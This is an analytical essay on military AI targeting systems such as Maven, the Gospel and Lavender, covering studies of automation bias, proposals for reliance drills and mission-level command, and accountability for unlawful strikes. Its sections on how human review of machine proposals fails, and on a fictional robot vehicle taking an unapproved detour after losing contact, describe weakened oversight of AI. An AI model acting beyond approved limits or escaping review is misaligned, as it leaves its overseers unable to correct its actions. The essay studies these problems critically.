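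Google supplied some of the early technology. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and Google let the contract expire. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over as the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which combines the results of the image recognition with many other kinds of information on one map. In 2024 the American headquarters for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a strike goes roughly as follows:

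1. Image-recognition software searches live drone or satellite pictures and puts a yellow box around a possible target.
2. An analyst checks the label.
3. A user selects the object as a target, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user picks one of these and orders the strike.
5. The user watches the result through the same sensors.

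Before Maven, staff copied information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is impressive, but exercises are easier than wars, and a smaller staff may include fewer people who would doubt a target, as some of those behind the front did in the Uruzgan case.

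In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. During the raid, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths. The ground commander called in an attack. The only survivor, who lost an arm, said the men inside had finished their day's work at an olive press. Two of them died. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat.

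The second case dates from February 2024, when an American official first said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that these strikes, in Iraq, had killed a civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars' count of alleged American strikes in Somalia, which rose from 64 in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 to 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Per strike, it rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

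Maven may not have caused any of this increase. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly exempted parts of Somalia from a rule that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, who commanded American special forces in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The looser rules applied throughout the second period but only during the last nine months of the first. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support this conclusion.

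### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has used software to propose both buildings and people as targets. The program for buildings, called the Gospel, turns surveillance data into lists of structures to attack. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets". Intelligence analysts told journalists that power targets were civilian structures and that the army hit them to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.

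Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas in the May 2021 campaign the machine produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. At that rate, the machine would have produced as many targets in the 11-day campaign as the army used to produce in 22 years. The army said its goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Common Dreams reported that one person who did this work described it as a factory, where there was no time to look deeply into a target and superiors counted how many targets the staff produced.

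Lavender proposes people as targets. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had direct experience of such software told Abraham how it worked. It scored almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on how closely their data resembled those of known militants. In a book on such "target machines", the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 gave examples of features that could raise a score, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing one's phone or address, which people fleeing a war also do.

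Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool with the same technology, used positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from confirmed examples of both groups, such as militants and civilians. The army instead had a list of suspected militants and a large population whose status nobody had established. The software identified characteristics that distinguished the people on the list and searched the rest of the population for others who shared them, so its results depended on whom the army had listed. One source said the list included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Including them made the software more likely to pick out other people with civilian jobs.

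About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and concluded that 90% belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. At its peak the software marked 37,000 people.

If the 90% held for all of them, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. That is about 0.16% of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million inhabitants, a false-alarm rate nearly the same as SKYNET's 0.18%. Yet SKYNET's list would have been almost entirely wrong and Lavender's mostly right, because militants were much more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to what share of the people on a list are there by mistake.

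But the 90% accuracy rate probably did not hold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that when the army ran short of targets on a given day, it lowered the score required for an attack. The software then began to propose police officers and civil defence workers as targets. A lower threshold adds the names with the weakest evidence, so the check in the second week could not establish how accurate those additions were.

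According to the officers, the only human check before bombing the home of a supposed junior militant was to confirm that the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice recording. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in just over 200 hours. The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said happened often.

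Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them came home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army used a tool with this function. The sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed its officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. People made that rule and decided to attack junior militants in their homes. Lavender made the policy practical, because the army had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and could not have found tens of thousands of them by hand.

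### The army's reply

The army disputes most of this. The Guardian published the army's full statement in *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The army said Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said it had no artificial intelligence system that identified militants or tried to predict who was one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It rejected outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

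The army's and the officers' accounts of the human check could both be partly true. The army's statement describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. Officers under pressure can reduce a required independent examination to 20 seconds.

The army's denial that any such system exists is much harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. The speaker said the unit ranked people by the tool's results and set a threshold, but stressed that humans made the decisions. Both statements can be true only if the army dropped the tool before October 2023 or is using the word "identifies" very narrowly in its denial.

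Fortune (2024) noted that the six officers were anonymous and that it could not verify their account, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or how widely the army used the tools. The officers had direct experience, so their account is still good evidence of what happened in their own units, but it is weaker evidence for the army as a whole. The army could settle much of the matter by publishing its approval records.

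### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data. With its help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what had been possible before. By 8 April they had struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

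By then Maven also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which users could question in ordinary English. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One (2026) cautioned against crediting Claude with all this, because the chatbot was one part of a much larger system. Language models can summarise thousands of detections and propose courses of action, while other software finds objects in the images. Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon broke with the company in 2026 after Anthropic refused to remove that restriction.

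Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him as saying that the tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. That speed makes it important to know how long people spent on their decisions. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many teams worked in parallel and planners had surely chosen a large share of the first day's targets before the war.

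Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that in the Iran war one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks (quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*). Even if that person worked 80 hours a week, 2,000 targets would leave less than five minutes for each. Sankar was promoting a product, and other people may have checked the targets afterwards, but the work he described was not careful review.

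Little public information exists about the software's accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts Maven's accuracy in recognising objects at roughly 60%. At that rate, an analyst's check of each label would be essential. Members of Congress have asked whether a person verified the target before a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* reports that the United States may not record which strikes involved artificial intelligence. Without such records, even the Pentagon could not compare the errors in strikes with and without the software.

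### More checking or more targets

The reported pace and human checks differ widely between the systems, and for Israel they also depend on who is describing them.

| System | Input | Output | Reported pace | Reported human step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET, 2012 | Phone metadata | A score for each phone | 55 million phones scored | Analysts sorted the results |
| The Gospel | Surveillance data | Buildings to attack | 100 targets a day in 2021 | Army: a person's own identification. Source: no time to look deeply |
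| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's people | A score for each person | Up to 37,000 people marked | Army: independent examination. Officers: about 20 seconds |
| Maven Smart System in Iran | Pictures, radar, intercepted communications and other data | Ranked targets, coordinates and weapons to use | About 340 targets struck a day | US commander: a person makes the final decision |

The first argument for these tools is that analysts do not have time to examine all the evidence. Some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan was never watched, and the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. If a family appears only in unwatched footage, software that finds them and alerts an analyst may prevent a strike.

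Better software might also have helped in Uruzgan, where the officers who doubted the threat could not quickly reach the ground commander. A shared map could have shown the commander how far away the vehicles were. B., who had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 2023, defended Lavender on another ground, arguing that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, but Lavender's output also reflected people's choices about whom to include in the training data and where to set the threshold. An error in either choice could affect thousands of names at once.

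CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. That is possible, because an analyst who no longer spends 97% of the day collecting data has much more time to think, but an army can also use that time to approve more targets. The Israeli officers said their superiors constantly demanded more targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the army used such tools more for speed than for accuracy, although they could have improved its targeting.

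More strikes do not necessarily win a war. In November 2026 Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He said the software was mainly meant to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that it did not address whether hitting them would achieve anything.

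The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon projects that use artificial intelligence for tasks such as identifying targets. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials from six had identified risks in using theirs in the field, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

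An army could use much of this software to look for reasons not to strike. Before anyone approved a target, a program could search recent pictures for children, check the building against the no-strike list and warn the analyst if the intelligence was old. Some warnings would be false alarms, and checking them would take time. Commanders would have to accept fewer strikes a day and stop judging their staff by how many targets they produce.

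## How well people check a machine's proposals

Armed forces that use targeting software usually promise that a person will approve every attack. The promise has little value unless that person would notice and refuse a wrong proposal. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people either to act on a wrong output, as when an officer approves a strike on a farmer because the software marked him as a fighter, or to fail to act because no alert came, as when an analyst misses a family in a video because the software drew no box around them. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is refusing good advice because it comes from a machine.

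### What a real check needs

If software proposes a house as the home of a militant, the officer who reviews the proposal needs information from another source to catch a mistake. If the software took the address from an old phone record, rereading that record will only give the same address, but a recent report from the street might show that the man has moved out. The officer also needs time to find that report, training in the mistakes this software tends to make, and the freedom to refuse. When superiors count approved targets, a refusal hurts the officer's standing immediately, while a wrong approval hurts it only if somebody later investigates the strike.

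Common definitions of human control only partly address how well people can check a machine's proposals. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises four elements that these definitions share: trained operators with clear information, the time and means to intervene, a reliable and well-tested system, and a framework for accountability. In this summary, the system itself supplies the information, so all four elements could be present and the operator could still have nothing to compare the machine's output with.

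The public cares whether a human approves lethal force. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of artificial intelligence. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

### How often people follow wrong advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave each person seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and people could change their answer.

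People with the least knowledge and experience of artificial intelligence changed their answer after the algorithm's advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge apparently made people overconfident in the technology. But the advice was sometimes right, so these rates include sensible changes as well as foolish ones. The 16% estimate also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about artificial intelligence correctly.

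In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people random advice from a robot in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian, for about two thirds of a second apiece. They then saw one picture again without its mark and had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy after the robot disagreed fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

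The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. A version that only displayed its opinion in a text box was nearly as persuasive as one that talked and gestured. Participants deferred partly because they could not look at the marked pictures again and were only about 55% confident to begin with. A military analyst can usually replay the video, but an analyst who has 20 seconds for each name, as one officer reported of Lavender, has little more chance to check than the participants did.

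People also follow wrong advice when the evidence stays in front of them. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues showed 295 people 80 faces and asked which were computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, and half the predictions were wrong. On average, people went along with 30 of the 40 correct predictions and 17 of the 40 wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as the 67% that people without predictions had scored in an earlier study. The results did not differ significantly between people who were told the predictions came from software and those who were told they came from other people, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

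Experienced people are better at catching a machine's mistakes, but wrong suggestions still mislead them. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

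### Cadets and sonar operators

Soldiers may do better than the public because they train for such decisions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the other group, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

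This is encouraging, but the cause of the difference is unclear. The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. The comparison group identified 52%, barely better than chance, so its members had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for the practice scores, but they could not separate the effect of military training from the kind of person West Point admits. The comparison group had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

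The 8.3% also understates how often a cadet would have approved a wrong proposal. It includes only cadets who changed their answer, and some of the others had probably made the same mistake as the AI on their own. In a real attack, a reviewer who made that mistake independently would also approve the strike.

The test closest to real military work involved 36 active-duty American personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues had them search realistic images with and without software that circled possible targets. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates that matched equipment in service. When rested, the operators accepted 27% of the false cues and rejected 22% of the correct ones. They found 79.4%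 of the targets with the software and 78.7% without it, a negligible difference, and it did not save them time.

The operators stayed awake for 24 hours and repeated the search at night and the next morning. They found as many targets as before, but by morning they had become more confident in their mistakes. Commanders use the operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. Nobody searched without the software at night, so the experiment cannot show whether the software kept tired operators from doing worse.

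| Study | People | Task | How far they followed the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 members of the public | Remembering which pictures showed enemies | Reversed 58% and 67% of answers when it disagreed at random |
| Pearson and colleagues | 295 members of the public | Telling real faces from generated ones | Went along with 43% of wrong predictions, from software or people |
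| *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | Rating mammograms | Gave the correct rating in only 20% to 46% of cases with a wrong suggestion |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Identifying aircraft | Switched to 8.3% of wrong answers |
| Smith and colleagues | 36 serving personnel | Finding objects on the seabed | Accepted 27% of false cues |

### Refusing good advice

The sonar operators rejected about one correct cue in five, so the same people sometimes trusted the software too much and sometimes too little. Kahn and colleagues also argue that people refused correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The number of trials they analysed almost equals the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave advice, so they seem to have included rounds where people had already chosen the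 right answer and had no reason to switch.

*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* offers better evidence of distrust. In that study, 57 computer science students judged recommendations taken from reports by the Dutch cyber security centre, and tended to disagree more when they believed an AI had written them. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then quickly lose trust in it after a mistake. One pilot thought that a single error by a system that prevents crashes into the ground would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

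In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often used a robot's advice as information but refused to let it settle the moral question. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This refusal may be a weaker safeguard than it appears, because targeting software mostly supplies facts, such as who lives in a house, rather than moral advice.

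A person and a machine together can in principle do better than either alone if they make different mistakes. If a sonar operator finds 79% of targets, a machine finds a hypothetical 80%, and their misses are unrelated, together they will find about 96%. The operators in the experiment fell far short of this. To reach it, they would have had to accept every correct cue for an object they had missed and keep searching where the software had found nothing. Smith and colleagues cite earlier military studies in which imperfect aids did improve people's detection. Those results favor the aids, but outperforming an unaided person is easier than outperforming both the person and the machine working alone.

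*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that the combined performance of people and machines tends to disappoint most where the machine alone outperforms people. Some philosophers conclude that people should sometimes defer to the machine. This is reasonable for a narrow task with a known error rate. In a war, however, the enemy changes its behaviour and the current error rate may be unknown, so a reviewer with outside information can be valuable even if the software is usually more accurate.

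### Counting the errors that get through

A simple model shows how these rates affect the number of mistaken approvals. Let N be the number of proposals, e the share that are wrong, and d the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one. The number of wrong proposals that reviewers approve is then

N × e × (1 − d).

If a machine made 1,000 proposals and 10% were wrong (both numbers are invented), reviewers who caught half of the 100 errors would approve 50 wrong proposals, and reviewers who caught 90% would approve 10. Reviewers who matched the rested sonar operators, who rejected 73% of false cues, would approve 27. At the most experienced radiologists' rate, they would approve about 55, and at the inexperienced radiologists' rate, about 80. Neither sonar nor mammograms closely resemble targeting, so these figures only illustrate the possible effect of plausible values of d, the share of errors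 that reviewers catch.

The chance of catching an error also depends on how much time reviewers have. If ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, they have 4,800 minutes in total. Every input in this table is invented, including the share of errors the reviewers catch.

| Proposals a day | Time for each | Wrong proposals, at 10% | Share of errors caught | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
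| 100 | 48 minutes | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 500 | 9.6 minutes | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 58 seconds | 500 | 20% | 400 |

From the first row to the last, the number of proposals rises 50-fold and wrong approvals rise 400-fold. If the reviewers could still catch 90% of errors while spending less than a minute on each proposal, they would approve only 50 wrong proposals in the last row. The dispute about fast targeting therefore depends on how quickly d falls as reviews get shorter. None of these experiments measured this decline for real targets.

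More accurate software makes fewer errors, but people may also catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but reviewers who used to catch 90% of errors relax and catch only 60%. Out of 1,000 proposals, wrong approvals would double from 10 to 20.

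An army can measure d, the share of a machine's errors that reviewers catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes in a machine's output to see whether its users notice. If reviewers reject 70 of 100 planted errors, d is about 70% for errors of that kind. A planted error could lead to a real strike, so drills would need a reliable way to remove every false target after the review, or would have to take place in exercises, where reviewers may be more alert. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones. Even so, a drill would give far better evidence of how well reviewers check than a rule requiring them to be careful.

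### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to show reviewers how uncertain the software is. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared people who knew an AI's error rate with others who knew only its success rate or had no figure, and concluded that warnings reduce the biases people pick up from an AI. The West Point cadets also responded to reliability, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they believed testing was still under way.

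But the adviser's accuracy in that experiment was random, so the label the cadets relied on was worthless. A confidence score on a targeting screen could mislead operators in the same way if engineers calculated it from last year's data and the enemy has since changed its habits. A high score may also make operators less likely to check a proposal, and so less likely to notice when it is wrong.

A second remedy is to require a second source, for example a recent picture as well as an intercepted call. In the model, an independent check that catches half of the remaining errors cuts 50 wrong approvals to 25. But the second source may not be independent. Both reports may come from the same informant, just as one fault may have misled two Patriot batteries in 2003. Staff who already believe the first source may also look only for evidence that agrees with it. The search also takes time, during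 which a real rocket launcher can drive away.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. Their own results give reason for caution, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the robot's and still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. Deciding first would still be useful because it creates a record of each disagreement, and an army could send those cases to a third person who does not know which answer came from the machine.

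Commanders could also set a minimum time for each review. With a ten-minute minimum, the ten reviewers in the model could handle no more than 480 proposals a day. Armies will object that delay can get their own soldiers killed when an enemy is about to fire. This objection is strong for defence against incoming missiles but weak for a list of houses to bomb over the coming week, so the minimum could apply only to planned strikes. A reviewer can still spend nine of the ten minutes waiting for the button to unlock, so the minimum would work best together with drills that test which errors reviewers catch.

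### Commanding the mission instead of each attack

Hepworth and colleagues propose a larger change, from meaningful human control to "meaningful human command". Their model is mission command, used in many Western armies, in which a commander states an operation's purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. A machine would receive the same kind of order. The commander would remain responsible for the mission but not approve each action.

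Critics of constant supervision argue that it needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that makes autonomous machines useful. They also note that armed forces already assign responsibility through the chain of command. A colonel, for example, is considered to have control over a battle without approving every shot a platoon fires.

In one fictional example, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle asks for permission, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

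The paper presents this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is, since a commander can still approve a detour after it has begun. It would be alarming in a weapon, because approval is of no use after the missile has landed. An armed machine that loses contact would need the opposite rule, that it must not exceed its limits without the commander's approval. That rule would give up some of the advantage under jamming that the proposal is meant to provide.

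It is also much harder to translate an order for an attack into something software can calculate. Software can work out whether a detour adds 5%, but "avoid excessive harm to civilians" has no such number. Human subordinates use shared training and a common culture to interpret vague orders, and the paper accepts that this kind of mutual trust does not extend to machines. It also says that researchers have no agreed way to define or measure a machine's understanding of a mission. A lieutenant who misreads an order usually affects one platoon, but software could repeat the same misreading in every vehicle that runs it.

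Human command works best where the commander can foresee what the machine will meet, as with missiles fired over open sea. The commander could spend hours on one plan instead of seconds on each of 1,000 proposals, which should catch more of the errors visible in advance, such as a hospital inside the attack area. But if the machine mistakes a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher after the order has gone out, no person reviews that choice, so d for that error is zero.

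## Who answers for an unlawful strike

There are five main ways to hold somebody to account for an unlawful air strike. A prosecutor can charge the people who carried out the attack, or charge a commander who failed to prevent it. Another state can bring a claim against the attacking state. The victims' families can sue that state or the weapon's maker, and the armed force can discipline its own members. Criminal charges depend on what the accused knew and intended, which is hard to establish when software chose the target.

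A strike can kill civilians lawfully, because the law of war permits some incidental harm. A strike can also break the law without being a crime, as Rona (2026) notes in *The Iranian School Strike*. An army that fails to check a target has violated its duty to take precautions, but a court can't convict anybody of a war crime for that failure alone.

### Criminal charges against the people who attack

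To convict someone, a court has to find both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. According to *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026), the relevant war crimes are wilfully attacking civilians and launching an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that the attackers did not properly direct at a military objective. An attacker who takes care but makes an honest mistake commits neither crime.

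It is less clear whether recklessness, which means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, is enough for a war crime. Lawfare holds that people who acted recklessly enough may be guilty of one. Bo says that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a case based only on recklessness might fail there even if another court would accept it.

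If software selects the target after launch, the operator has no belief about that target, and the software has no state of mind at all. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, adds that international courts try only human beings and that punishing a machine would be pointless. On its reading, a person would be directly liable only for deploying the weapon intending to commit a crime. Even then, the operator and the programmers could blame each other for the instructions that led to the killing.

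A decision-support system creates a different problem. The officer who approves its proposal does have a state of mind, but probably believes that the target is valid because the system listed it as valid. A prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knew of a serious risk that the system was wrong. A displayed confidence of 95% would help the defence, even if engineers had calculated it badly.

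### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates under their effective control were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch found that nearly every part of this test fails for an autonomous weapon.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine without intentions cannot commit one. Even if a court ignored that requirement, a commander would be liable only after receiving alarming information about the weapon before the strike, and it is unclear what would count. If one machine has mistaken a civilian for a fighter, the commander may be on notice about that machine only, or about every machine running the same software. It is also unclear whether that mistake would put the commander on notice that the software misjudges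 proportionality. The commander may be unable to prevent an attack that happens faster than a person can react or after the radio link has failed, and nobody can punish the weapon afterwards.

Human Rights Watch argues that a soldier who murders a civilian without warning can stand trial even if the commander is innocent, but that if an autonomous weapon kills a civilian without warning, there may be nobody to try until someone has noticed and reported the problem.

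### Claims against states and manufacturers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapon they use, and a claimant need not prove that any individual meant to commit a crime. Human Rights Watch accepts that it would be relatively easy to assign responsibility to the state that used an autonomous weapon. Software therefore makes little difference to state responsibility in principle. Enforcing that responsibility is harder, because the International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

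State responsibility can bring compensation without a ruling on fault, as happened after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. American courts barred suits by the heirs of the dead. Iran took its case to the International Court of Justice, but the two countries settled in 1996, before any court had decided whether anyone had done wrong. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

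The United States government generally consents to be sued in American courts, but families cannot sue it over policy choices (which would probably include the choice of a weapon), combat activities in wartime, or harm that occurred in a foreign country. Human Rights Watch concentrated on American law because the United States is unusually friendly to people who sue, so a victim who cannot win there has little chance elsewhere.

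Manufacturers share much of this protection. An American contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not hide a danger it knew about. This defence is weaker if the military bought a standard product, a limit that may matter more now than in 2015 because armed forces buy so much commercial software. Contractors also have immunity for harm in combat, which shielded the manufacturer of the air defence system on the Vincennes from liability.

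Even without immunity, a family would have to show that the product was defective. If a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a defect. A civilian's death does not support the same inference, because a weapon can kill civilians while working as designed. The family could argue instead that the design was unreasonably dangerous, but they would need to hire expensive experts and show that a safer design was possible, and the government might refuse to reveal how the software works.

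A no-fault scheme, like those for people injured by vaccines, would avoid this problem by paying anyone who could prove harm. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to one and objects that compensation is not accountability, because it neither blames nor deters anyone. Such a scheme would indeed blame nobody, but whether it deters depends on the size of the payments. A state that had to pay a large sum for every mistaken strike would have a reason to buy better software.

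### Military discipline

Armed forces can punish carelessness that falls short of a crime. In the American system, staff first check whether US forces were operating at the place and time of a reported strike, then assess whether they more likely than not harmed civilians. A commander may also order an administrative inquiry, often called a 15-6 investigation after the Army regulation that governs it. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* explains that an officer collects records and statements, makes findings, and can recommend discipline, payments to victims, or changes in procedure. If evidence of a crime appears, the officer should refer the case to criminal investigators.

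The article draws on a study of more than 200 such inquiries. Investigators relied mainly on the military's own records, rarely visited the site or sought out survivors, and often lacked training in interviewing. These weaknesses are serious when a mistaken record caused the strike.

Disciplinary action is the most promising way to hold people accountable for unlawful strikes involving decision-support software, because it can be used against an officer who ignored a required check or a commander who removed one. It works less well if everybody followed the procedure. If the rules allowed 20 seconds for each target and the officer spent 20 seconds, the fault lies with the people who wrote the rules, and they usually outrank the person who orders the inquiry.

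### The responsibility gap

Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban fully autonomous weapons, partly because it expected limits on their use to fail. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had raised a similar worry in 2004, when he argued that machines that keep learning after they leave the factory create a responsibility gap. In his view, makers and users cannot predict what such a machine will do, so they do not control it well enough to deserve blame. *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) describes one of his examples, software that learns to recognise lung cancer cells under a microscope.

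In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not let autonomous weapons make life-and-death decisions, because nobody could fairly be held responsible if one killed unlawfully. The rules of just war presuppose that somebody is responsible for the deaths each side causes. Sparrow reasoned that the designers may have warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, and that its autonomy breaks the connection between their work and what it later does. He also argued that it would be unfair to blame a commander for a decision the commander did not control, and that the machine cannot be punished.

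Most of the dispute is about what a person must control to be responsible for a strike. If they must choose each target, Sparrow is right that no one can fairly be held responsible when a weapon selects its own. If they only need to control the risk, by deciding whether, where and when to use the weapon, a commander can be responsible without knowing what it will hit.

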